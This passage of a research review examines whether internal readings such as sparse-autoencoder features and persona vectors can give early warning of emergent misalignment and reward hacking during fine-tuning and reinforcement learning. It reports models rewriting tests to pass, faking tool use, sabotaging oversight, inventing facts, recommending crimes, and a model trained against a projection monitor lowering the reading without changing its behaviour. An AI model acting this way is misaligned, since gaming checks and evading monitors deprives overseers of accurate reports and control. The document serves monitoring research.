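Several other features concern sarcasm. Feature #89 activates on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on satire in reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. They are related but distinct, with cosine similarities between 0.19 and 0.33. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated #55 more and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. This is consistent with the models treating the obviously wrong advice as a joke.

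No single feature reproduced all the effects of fine-tuning. The models trained on bad advice recommended crimes and got more facts wrong, while steering GPT-4o with feature #10 made it recommend crimes but didn't increase its factual errors. A developer who monitored only feature #10 would measure only part of the change.

The rise in feature #10's activity alone perfectly separated the models trained on incorrect data from those trained on correct data in all nine domains. Even its average activity on a single evaluation prompt was usually enough to separate them. The result is less impressive as a forecast because Wang and colleagues picked the feature using many of the same models, all of which descended from GPT-4o and were trained on data from the same pipeline. Betley and colleagues wrote the evaluation prompts to draw out misbehavior, and the separation was also weaker on everyday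 instructions, which are more like conversations about tax forms.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the features without the evaluation prompts, using only examples from the training data. Feature #10 ranked 58th, and #31, #55 and #89 ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd respectively. A developer who didn't know what kind of misbehavior to expect could still have found them by examining the top hundred or so features. A ranking based on game transcripts would be harder to interpret, since features for deceit should be active whenever the model bluffs.

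### What "early" meant

The main early-warning result comes from mixing good and bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones. Feature #10 was clearly more active with as little as 5 percent bad data, for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice. They report a misalignment score of 0 percent at that point. The score became clearly nonzero at 25 percent bad data for health advice, where it was 5.8 percent. For code it reached 0.7 percent at 75 percent bad data and passed 10 percent only when nearly all the data was bad. (The zero isn't quite exact for health, since two of the mixtures with less than 25 percent bad answers scored 0.2 percent.)

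These are separate models, each measured at the end of its training. The experiment therefore shows that feature #10 responds to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment score does, but not that it rises sooner within one run. In a run on entirely bad data, the feature and the score might cross their thresholds within a few steps of each other, leaving no useful lead time.

A score of zero also leaves room for a small true rate. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each answer, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 percent confidence:

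p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Wang and colleagues mention that a score of 0.1 percent in a related experiment came from a single ambiguous answer, which implies between 670 and 2,000 answers per model. If the mixture models gave 1,000 answers each, a score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 misaligned answers per million to prompts like these.

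The real bound is looser because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which is why Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. If all the answers to a prompt always agreed, the test would amount to 44 observations, and a clean result would be consistent with a rate of up to about 7 percent.

So the models with 5 percent bad data may already have been slightly misaligned. If so, feature #10 was a more sensitive measure of a change already present in their behavior, and a larger behavioral test might have detected it too.

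The comparison also favors the feature by setting a graded reading against a count of rare events. Behavior can be graded too. Nadaf takes a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer to each of a set of prompts, and computes

margin = average log-probability of the misaligned answers − average log-probability of the aligned answers

Suppose that training raises the probability of a particular misaligned answer from one in a billion to one in ten million. No realistic number of samples would reveal this, but the log-probability margin of the misaligned answer over the aligned one would rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, if the aligned answer's probability stayed the same. An internal reading has to outperform such a measure before anyone can claim that it detects a change not yet detectable in behavior. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their internal readings with a measure of this kind.

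In a wider set of behavioral tests on the code mixtures, the test for insecure code exceeded its baseline before the tests for broader misbehavior did as the share of insecure code grew. Checking whether the model has picked up the trained habit therefore gives some early warning. This check would be of little use in game training, where the developer expects the model to bluff during play.

### The reward hacker that scored zero

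The other early-warning result concerns reward hacking. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheat by altering tests, skipping them, or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0 percent for misalignment, yet #10 was more active than in a control model trained on honest solutions. The increase was smaller than in the models trained on bad advice.

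Wang and colleagues suspected subtler problems and ran three more tests. In the first, they asked the model questions that required a tool it didn't have and counted its confident answers. In the second, they gave it a chance to remove safety oversight while pursuing another goal. In the third, they asked it about events after its training data ended. They ran the same tests on a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had learned to cheat during RL.

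| | GPT-4o trained on cheating | GPT-4o control | o3-mini that cheats | o3-mini control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main misalignment score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool deception | 17.8% | 6.6% | 27.1% | 17.3% |
| Oversight sabotage | 45.7% | 22.9% | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| Invented facts | 8.3% | 4.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| Feature #10 | raised | baseline | not reported | not reported |

The cheating GPT-4o showed no sign of a problem on the main test, but on the other tests it was roughly twice as likely as its control to sabotage oversight or invent facts, and nearly three times as likely to fake the use of a tool. A developer who had run those tests would have learned about the problem without examining the model's internals. Feature #10 could still help a developer who hasn't thought of the right test, because its activation rose even though Wang and colleagues had selected it for a different kind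 of misbehavior.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports measuring several behaviors separately. It reports results from eight open-weight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, and argues that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts. Deception increased particularly consistently across the models. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the results may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

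Deception was also #10's weakest area. Steering GPT-4o toward #10 increased oversight sabotage and invented facts but not tool deception. When Wang and colleagues repeated their model diffing on the reward hacker, they found another feature that was most active on conversations in which one character lies to another and had the second-largest effect on tool deception. This feature looks more relevant than #10 for an assistant trained to bluff, but the researchers found it by ranking features on prompts from the three tests that had already exposed the behavior.

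### The reinforcement learning runs

Wang and colleagues observed emergent misalignment from RL. They trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or cars. They also trained a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which had gone through post-training without the safety data. Misalignment increased in many of these runs and was stronger in the helpful-only model. The safety-trained model's run on health advice collapsed and never earned much reward. Graders that rewarded accurate answers caused no misalignment.

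The evidence from these runs is the models' answers and written reasoning. Before RL, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT while reasoning. After RL, models rewarded for bad advice sometimes wrote that they were playing someone else, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. They did so more often than the original model or models rewarded for good advice, though in fewer than a tenth of their reasoning texts. OpenAI warns that reading a model's reasoning may not stay this useful.

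Wang and colleagues report no SAE readings for any o3-mini run, including those with bad-advice graders and those involving reward hacking. Their SAE came from GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o reward hacker learned from written examples, so their early-warning evidence comes entirely from supervised fine-tuning. Tool deception and oversight sabotage increased as o3-mini learned to cheat during RL, but there are no internal readings from the same checkpoints to compare with these increases.

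A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer, which reveals a lot about its author. Since so little information was enough to make o3-mini misaligned, Wang and colleagues infer that the RL training probably drew on a representation the model already had. They also suggest that a model's starting behavior matters more in RL, because RL can only reinforce what the model itself produces. That could explain why the helpful-only model fared worse. An honest assistant rarely lies to users, so RL has few such lies to reinforce, but bluffing is acceptable in poker, so training on the game would supply plenty of examples.

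### Readings within a single run

Measuring lead time requires tracking both the reading and the behavior through one run. Wang and colleagues did this in reverse, taking the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and training it further on good data. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment score from 17.7 percent to 0.1 percent within 30 steps of four examples each. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent after 35 steps. The activity of feature #10 followed the same trend as the score, with no reported lead. After the health training, the feature's activity was still above its original level, although the misbehavior had almost gone. It is unclear from this experiment whether that is a trace of the old character or a harmless residue.

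In some runs, behavioral tests alone can catch the change in time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models on insecure code and tested a checkpoint every five steps. In the runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task before any misalignment appeared. The last safe checkpoint typically fell between steps 8 and 24 of 40. A developer could stop there and lose little task performance. Self-play has no such obvious stopping point, because the opponent keeps improving and the task is never finished.

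*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven trait directions. Across 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to build them, the monitors missed 1.8 percent of the misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the others. They also outperformed monitors based on sparse autoencoder features. The error rates measure how accurately the monitors classify a checkpoint, not how early they warn of misalignment. Even if the monitors give no advance warning, they take little compute, so a developer can check many more checkpoints.

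One axis accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance in the movement. On another dataset, harmless training also moved the models substantially, and the pattern across all seven directions distinguished the harmful runs, so a high reading on one direction could be a false alarm.

Nadaf looked for a signal in the first update to the weights. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first update on insecure code pushed the margin toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code framed as educational. Across prompts, the size of this first push predicted how far the margin would move over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80.

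The signal has serious problems as an alarm, though. The first update on ordinary chat data pushed toward misaligned answers harder than the first update on insecure code did. The first push mostly predicted how easily any training moves the margin on a given prompt. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. An alarm based on the difference at the first step would have flagged the insecure-code models, which if anything gave fewer misaligned answers by the end.

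*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical. It also reports misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Internal signals, such as the size of the gradients, changed at inconsistent times and did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Because these signals describe the weight updates rather than the model's position along a trait direction, this result is not direct evidence against persona features. It does make it risky to assume that every change in behavior has an internal precursor.

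### Falling features and features the ranking misses

A model's character can also shift when some of its features become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, applied the same procedure to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature that fell most is most active on clear explanatory text, such as that in consumer guides. It is also the most active of all the features on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it by steering brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with under 1 percent of answers incoherent.

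Removing such features from the original model increased misalignment much less than restoring them in the fine-tuned model reduced it. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment, such as #10, from features that protect against it. It speculates that taking on any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, a drop in the assistant feature, like a drop along the Assistant Axis, wouldn't show whether a game-trained model had become worse.

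Ranking features by how much they change can miss the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, select features by their estimated effect on a particular answer. Let a be the activation at a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d the feature's direction and g the gradient, which describes how the log-loss of the answer changes as the activation changes. (A higher log-loss means a less probable answer.) Then

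attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The attribution approximates how much the log-loss would rise if the feature were set to its average level. For example, if g · d is −0.2, more of the feature makes the answer more likely. If the feature is also 3 units above average, its attribution is 0.6. A feature with a stronger potential effect, say g · d = −0.5, gets an attribution of zero if it is exactly at its average, because it contributed nothing to this answer.

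Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the difference in attribution between good and bad answers to the same prompts, using 35 pairs of answers for a model with emergent misalignment and 148 for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behavior than the top 100 by change in activity. The same feature, associated with outrage and provocative political writing, ranked first both times. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40.

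Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by change in activity to do even worse after broader training that teaches a model many things at once. Training on a varied set of games is closer to such broad training than training on a few thousand examples of bad advice is. Attribution avoids this weakness and needs only one model. However, it requires examples of the misbehavior, so it can help explain a character shift after someone has seen it but cannot warn of one beforehand.

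### The same features in other models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a counterpart trained on good answers from the same field, instead of with the original model, so any change due to the subject matter alone cancels out. The same comparison would help with the worry that a poker-trained model's activations simply shift toward cards and betting.

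Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection to character. Of those that were clearly related to it, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

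About a fifth of the hand-picked features caused misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning did. Random features from the same top 200 almost never had any effect. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered, which is consistent with GPT-4o, where nine features rose more than feature #10.

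Vetter and colleagues judged each model on 240 answers. Most of the well-trained twins gave no misaligned answers, but by the 3/n rule their true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as 1.25 percent.

The training method may also determine whether a persona direction matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B that causes broad misalignment. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and report that whether training recruits the direction depends on the method. If two forms of supervised fine-tuning can differ in this way, we can't infer from the GPT-4o results what competitive RL would do.

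### Where the features come from

The features appear to form long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training. But the vectors' direction kept changing, and the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training.

Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models to look for the kind of text that might have shaped the features. The documents that most activated the harmful features were about villains, domination and abuse. Sarcasm features responded to mockery and cynical criticism on almost any topic. The companies that made the models don't publish their training data, so the documents came from an open collection. The results therefore suggest what kind of text shaped the features but don't prove it.

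Training on such documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. When Vetter and colleagues reformatted the documents as questions and answers but kept the human wording, the misalignment rate stayed below 5 percent, and the higher rates came with a lot of incoherence. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, the rate in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4 percent, with incoherence under 10 percent. Question-answer pairs based on random documents reached 4.0 percent. Both the theme and the form of the text seem to affect the misalignment rate.

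Wang and colleagues likewise found little effect from flawed human answers. Models trained on these answers became misaligned only to the extent that they also became incoherent, and #10 stayed low. Vetter and colleagues tentatively suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than teaching a new one. If they are right, the form of game training could allow a character shift, because in self-play the model writes its own training text in the assistant's role.

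### Why training moves persona directions

Beckmann and Butlin describe persona vectors as gateways to behavior a model can already produce. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model to give evil answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the capacity to produce them must already be in the weights. Moving the activations along one persona direction makes all of these answers accessible. A LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector to every activation, and if that vector points along a persona direction, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training takes this route because it is more efficient than learning the narrow behavior separately.

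Wang and colleagues tested part of this account by steering the original GPT-4o toward #10 and measuring how well it then predicted each training dataset. The prediction error fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice therefore directly rewards a higher #10 from the start. The change in error also distinguished bad datasets from good ones fairly well, so a developer might use it to check data before training. For example, if steering toward a deception feature made the winning side's moves in a set of game transcripts more probable, reinforcing those moves would tend to raise the feature.

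A rise during play could still be confined to play. The gateway account predicts a general shift when one direction serves many situations and the training doesn't teach the model to distinguish them. Nadaf has some evidence on this. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four unrelated domains produced more broad misalignment than the sum of the separate effects or the variety of the data could explain. Training on a variety of games might have a similar effect. A developer who trains on poker, haggling and Werewolf, hoping for skills that carry over, may also be teaching the model that deception works everywhere.

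## Trait readings during reinforcement learning on non-game tasks

Before using trait readings to monitor competitive RL, a developer would want to know whether the readings track behavior when a model learns from rewards instead of examples. Developers would also usually extract the trait direction once, before training, so it must still represent the same trait as the weights change. Researchers have begun to test both conditions on coding, math and multiple-choice questions, where the model's mistakes are easier to identify than in a game.

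### A coding task with a loophole

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. In the runs relevant here, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody told it to. Replacing the tests with a line that always succeeded earned the full 3.5 without solving the problem.

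The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, here 16 attempts. If one attempt earns 3.5 and the other 15 earn 0.5, the successful one scores about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 earn 0.5, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a problem is too hard for the model, a single successful cheat may therefore be the only thing it can learn from.

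Both models went through the same three phases across five random seeds each. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but kept real checks, which their own code then failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements, and cheating became the main behavior. In a final evaluation with the loophole still open, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9 percent of the time and Llama-3.2 78.9 percent.

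The return to cheating depended on how much reward honest work earned. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama-3.2, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A negotiation game might have the same effect if honest offers rarely win.

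### The shortcut, deception and evaluation-awareness scores

To examine the activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of contrasting sentences for each of three concepts: shortcut-taking, deception and evaluation awareness. None of the sentences were about coding. In one shortcut-taking pair, the first speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, and the second plans to fix the underlying problem. The deception pairs contrast hiding one's intentions with being open about them, and the evaluation awareness pairs contrast performing for an observer with working on a problem for its own sake.

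Each direction is the difference between two average activations, as with a persona vector. But here the model reads sentences instead of writing answers in character, and the activations come from the last token of each sentence, at layers 60 to 75 percent of the way through the model. Wu and Tang computed each direction from 60 pairs and checked it on the other 20. All three directions ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 pairs.

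The shortcut score stayed flat when the models had no access to the tests, but rose with the rate of cheating when they did. Wu and Tang measured how well the score separated cheating attempts from the rest using the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen cheating attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen attempt without cheating. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. The shortcut direction reached 97.0, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57. The result therefore doesn't simply reflect cheating attempts being longer or written in a different style.

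Even with an AUC of 97, most of a monitor's warnings can be false alarms when cheating is rare, which is when a warning would be most useful. Suppose the scores for cheating and non-cheating attempts follow bell curves with the same spread. A threshold that catches 90 percent of cheating attempts would then also flag about 8 percent of the others. If one attempt in 1,000 involves cheating, the monitor will flag about 93 non-cheating attempts for each cheating attempt it catches.

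The deception direction did much worse. Its score rose only modestly in both models, and the scores of cheating and other attempts overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed almost flat in Llama-3.2. Wu and Tang take this to mean that the models represent cheating more as an opportunistic shortcut than as a deliberate strategy. The wording of the sentences may also explain some of the difference. The shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is almost exactly what the models did. The deception sentences describe a secret agenda, which a fake test made of print statements may not involve.

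Many people would call a fake test deceptive, yet a direction built from sentences about deception barely registered it. This is a problem for monitoring the bluffing assistant, because its developer would most want to track deceptiveness. The developer could get a stronger reading by writing sentences that closely describe the expected misbehavior, but would need to know in advance what to expect.

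The readings also come from the coding attempts, so they are like measurements of deceptiveness taken during a poker hand. Wu and Tang report no scores from ordinary conversations, so their results don't show whether the models' character changed. They also don't separate the change caused by differences in the text from the change caused by differences in how the models process it. The text alone could account for the whole effect, since a cheating attempt visibly contains a rewritten test function.

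### Whether any score rose before the behavior

Wu and Tang report no analysis of lead time, and a rise in the average score doesn't imply any. Let h be the share of attempts that cheat, a the average shortcut score of the attempts that don't, and b the average score of those that do. Then

average score = (1 − h)a + hb

If attempts without cheating score a = 1 and attempts with cheating score b = 5, the average is 1.4 when 10 percent of attempts cheat and 3 when half of them do. As long as a and b stay fixed, the average depends only on the cheating rate. It could give early warning only if a rose first, meaning that attempts without any cheating drifted toward the shortcut direction before cheating became common. The average score closely followed the cheating rate, as we would expect with no such drift.

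The setup was also poorly suited to testing whether the score rises before cheating does, because both models tried to cheat from the first step. The most informative period is probably between steps 10 and 25, when they had largely gone back to honest attempts. A rise in the score of those attempts before cheating returned would have been an early warning. Wu and Tang track the average score over time and compare the scores of different kinds of attempts, but they don't report the score for each kind over time.

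They did find a use for the score during training. If an attempt's shortcut score is z standard deviations above the average for its group, they replace its reward r with

r′ = r · (1 − ασ(z))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and α = 2. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. For any positive z, σ(z) is more than a half, so the adjusted reward is negative. A successful cheat with z = 1 gets about −1.6 instead of 3.5.

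This reduced cheating to 24.9 percent in Phi-4-mini and 15.1 percent in Llama-3.2. In Qwen3 models, cheating fell from 79.0 to 18.1 percent with 4 billion parameters and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent with 8 billion. A penalty from a judge model that only read the attempts reduced cheating to 31.6 percent in Phi-4-mini and 23.6 percent in Llama-3.2. The internal score therefore worked better than the judge, but the judge achieved most of the reduction without using the model's internals.

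Wu and Tang also removed the positive part of the shortcut direction from the activations while the models wrote their attempts. Phi-4-mini still ended up cheating 72.3 percent of the time and Llama-3.2 53.4 percent. The direction is a good marker of this kind of cheating, but the models can evidently learn to cheat without much activation along it.

### A penalty that moved the projection the wrong way

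A student project at Stanford tested a persona vector during RL. The student extracted a sycophancy vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20, then trained the model with GRPO on science questions with two possible answers. Before each question, the user claimed that the wrong answer was right. One run rewarded only correct answers. Two others, with different random seeds, also subtracted a penalty based on a judge model's score of how far the reasoning deferred to the user's belief. A further run also penalized the projection of the model's activations onto the persona vector.

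The student compared each trained model with the original on the same 200 new questions.

| Reward | Change in judge's score (0 to 100) | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −3.0 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| With judge penalty, seed 0 | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| With judge penalty, seed 1 | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| With judge and projection penalties | −1.7 (not significant) | −2.76 |

With the judge penalty, the judge rated the answers as less sycophantic, but the sycophancy projection rose. The rise was small, about a tenth of the projection's standard deviation across the original model's answers. It came from the text of the answers, since the original model's projection was already 0.32 higher on the new answers from the first of these runs than on the old ones, and the trained model gave almost the same figure.

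It isn't clear which measure was wrong, or whether either was. The vector was built from prompts that elicit flattery and agreement in general, while the judge scored only whether the reasoning deferred to the user's claim. An answer that warmly acknowledges the user's view before rejecting it might therefore get a low score from the judge but a high projection onto the vector. Baez and colleagues found that sycophancy can involve nearly perpendicular directions, which makes this kind of disagreement less surprising.

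The last run is more worrying for monitoring. Once the projection was part of the reward, it fell by more than a standard deviation, while the judge's score barely changed. About 27 percent of the fall remained when both models processed the same text, so training had partly changed how the model represented its answers. A developer who saw only the projection would have concluded that sycophancy had fallen sharply.

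These results come from one student's work on one model and one trait, with a single run of the last condition. Wu and Tang had more success with a trait score in the reward and confirmed it by counting actual cheats. Their penalty stopped at the group average, so their models gained nothing by pushing the score further down, whereas the student's model could keep earning reward by lowering the projection. Still, a developer who wants to use a projection as an independent check on game training has good reason to keep it out of the reward.

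### Cosine similarity and the stability of directions

A direction extracted before RL is useful afterwards only if it still corresponds to the same trait. Researchers usually test this by re-extraction, which means computing the direction afresh in the trained model, and then comparing the two. The cosine similarity of directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two arrows, not on their lengths. In the earlier two-number example, the arrow for deceptiveness was (4, 3). If the arrow after training were (0, 5), the cosine would be 15/25 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to 8 degrees and one of 0.45 to 63 degrees. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so 0.45 still indicates a substantial relationship.

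The cosine also determines how much of a difference can be measured along the old direction. Suppose the centers of the honest and deceptive clusters are 10 units apart in the trained model. Along a pre-training direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the new one, they are only 4.5 units apart. A developer using the old direction would see less than half of any movement between the clusters. Changes in the activations unrelated to deception could also move the reading.

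Published results differ sharply on how stable directions are under RL. Wu and Tang re-extracted all three of their directions after training with and without the loophole, and found cosines of at least 0.99 with the originals. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on math word problems. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual-recall questions had an average cosine of 0.45 between the two models.

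| | Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 and 3 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Concepts | Shortcuts, deception, evaluation awareness | Reasoning versus factual recall |
| Text used | Matched pairs of sentences | Questions from four datasets |
| Token | Last token of the sentence | Last token of the prompt |
| Layers | 60 to 75 percent of the way through | All 28 |
| RL task | Coding | Math word problems |
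| Cosine before and after RL | At least 0.99 | 0.45 on average, 0.17 at the lowest |

Nabi found that in the smaller model, a classifier trained on the new activations separated the two kinds of questions with an AUC of 1.00 (here on a scale from 0 to 1), the same as before RL. Some direction in the trained model therefore still separates them, but it may not be the old one, because Nabi evaluated each model with its own direction.

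The choice of concept probably explains part of the disagreement. Training on math word problems could easily change how a model represents math questions, which make up half of Nabi's data. Wu and Tang's sentences, by contrast, have nothing to do with coding. Nabi's direction may also partly reflect vocabulary, since a simple classifier based on the words in each question was right 96 percent of the time. A deceptiveness direction built from conversations about taxes might therefore survive poker training better than one built from poker hands.

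The choice of token may matter as much. RL changes how a model answers, which could affect the last prompt token most. This fits *Represented but misread*, where classifiers transferred less well at that position. The layers differ too. In Nabi's model, the directions agreed best in the earliest layers and worst around layer 15, after which agreement partly recovered. Wu and Tang's range would correspond to roughly layers 17 to 21 in that model, where agreement may already have recovered somewhat.

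Two other features of Nabi's data make the figure of 0.45 hard to interpret. First, the old and new activations for the same question had an average cosine of only 0.49 at the last layer, so the whole space may have rotated. If it did, the figure is weak evidence about reasoning in particular. Comparing directions for unrelated concepts would show whether they had rotated equally, but Nabi didn't include any. Second, the trained model came from elsewhere, so this comparison can't show when the rotation happened or which part of the training caused it.

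We also shouldn't expect two good directions to agree perfectly. Nabi computed the direction both as a difference between averages and from the weights of a trained classifier. Within the original model, the two had an average cosine of about 0.85, falling to about 0.73 near layer 15, although both separated the questions almost perfectly. Such differences can't explain the whole drop to 0.45, because that figure comes from applying the same formula to the same questions in both models.

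Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from pre-training still worked after post-training. The post-training of OLMo-3-7B had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on tasks with automatically checkable results. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly during the second stage, and RL weakened it only a little further.

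This is encouraging, but steering is a weaker test of stability than re-extraction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered successfully even with early vectors that had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. Pushing the activations 10 units along such a vector moves them about 3 units along the later one. A stronger push can make up for this loss in steering, but not in measurement. The result was also weaker in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The RL stage also rewarded correct answers, so it put little pressure on the model's representation of evil to change.

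On balance, the evidence suggests that trait directions in the middle-to-late layers stay somewhat stable through training, at least when the text used to extract them is unlike the training task, but it isn't strong enough for a developer to skip checking. Running the same texts through the models from before and after training would give the cleanest comparison. If each model writes its own examples, as in the standard persona-vector method, a low cosine similarity between their directions could simply mean that the trained model plays an honest or deceptive character differently.

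### What grows when the training is harmless

Even RL that doesn't reward bad behavior changes a model's activations, and a monitor has to allow for those changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes across 13 checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math with GRPO. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as Wang and colleagues had for GPT-4o, but trained it on activations pooled from the original model and every checkpoint. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and the SAE can include features that appear only during RL.

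The changes were small and gradual, and only about ten features moved substantially. The largest shift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew were mostly active on arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The features that shrank included those for connecting text and for the objects and units in a problem.

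Du and colleagues then added the directions of the growing features to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the 17.5 percent from RL. Accuracy measured without the format requirement changed much less. Early in training, then, the model had mostly learned to put its answers in the required format.

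About 86 percent of the growth in these features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. An alarm based on total internal change would have gone off early in this run, even though the change was harmless. The same could happen in game training as the model learns to write its moves in the required format. A developer could estimate this effect by training a second copy on the same game format with rewards that don't depend on beating an opponent.

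Some changes may not correspond to a fixed direction. Du and colleagues found that removing a small set of arithmetic features greatly reduced the model's accuracy at solving problems, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement from RL. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain as it writes. Nobody knows whether a learned habit of deception would work the same way. If it did, a projection averaged over an answer could miss much of it.

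### Forecasts from behavior alone

A behavioral method already gives useful warnings about reward hacking before training begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts will cheat. They use coding problems with the same kind of loophole as in Wu and Tang's experiments, and another in which the model can hard-code answers to visible examples. Their simulator doesn't use activations. For each problem, it keeps only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, will cheat or will do neither, and updates them after each simulated step. In simplified form, the rule is

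new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Both α and β depend on the latest batch of attempts. α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while β lets cheating on one problem make cheating on others more likely. Deng and colleagues fit these effects to a few real training runs, then simulate runs with other settings, starting from a sample of the untrained model's attempts.

A simulator fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the results of eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error in the median onset was 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of the same setup to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent, because onset varies so much from run to run. The simulator also ranked the setups well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order.

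How often a model cheated before training was not enough to predict when cheating would take over. It took over earlier when the model had more attempts per problem or saw easy problems first. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four better problem orderings, which in real training delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard ones. An internal reading taken only before training would probably be inadequate too, because it contains no information about the order of the problems or the number of attempts.

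This is a demanding comparison for trait readings, which have not yet been shown to change before behavior does during RL. However, the simulator needs someone to define the misbehavior and label it in earlier runs. It could probably learn to predict when a game-playing model will start bluffing on half its hands, but a developer would already expect the bluffing. To predict lies in conversations about taxes, it would need earlier runs in which someone had noticed such lies. Misbehavior in half of all attempts is also a very late threshold for an alarm.

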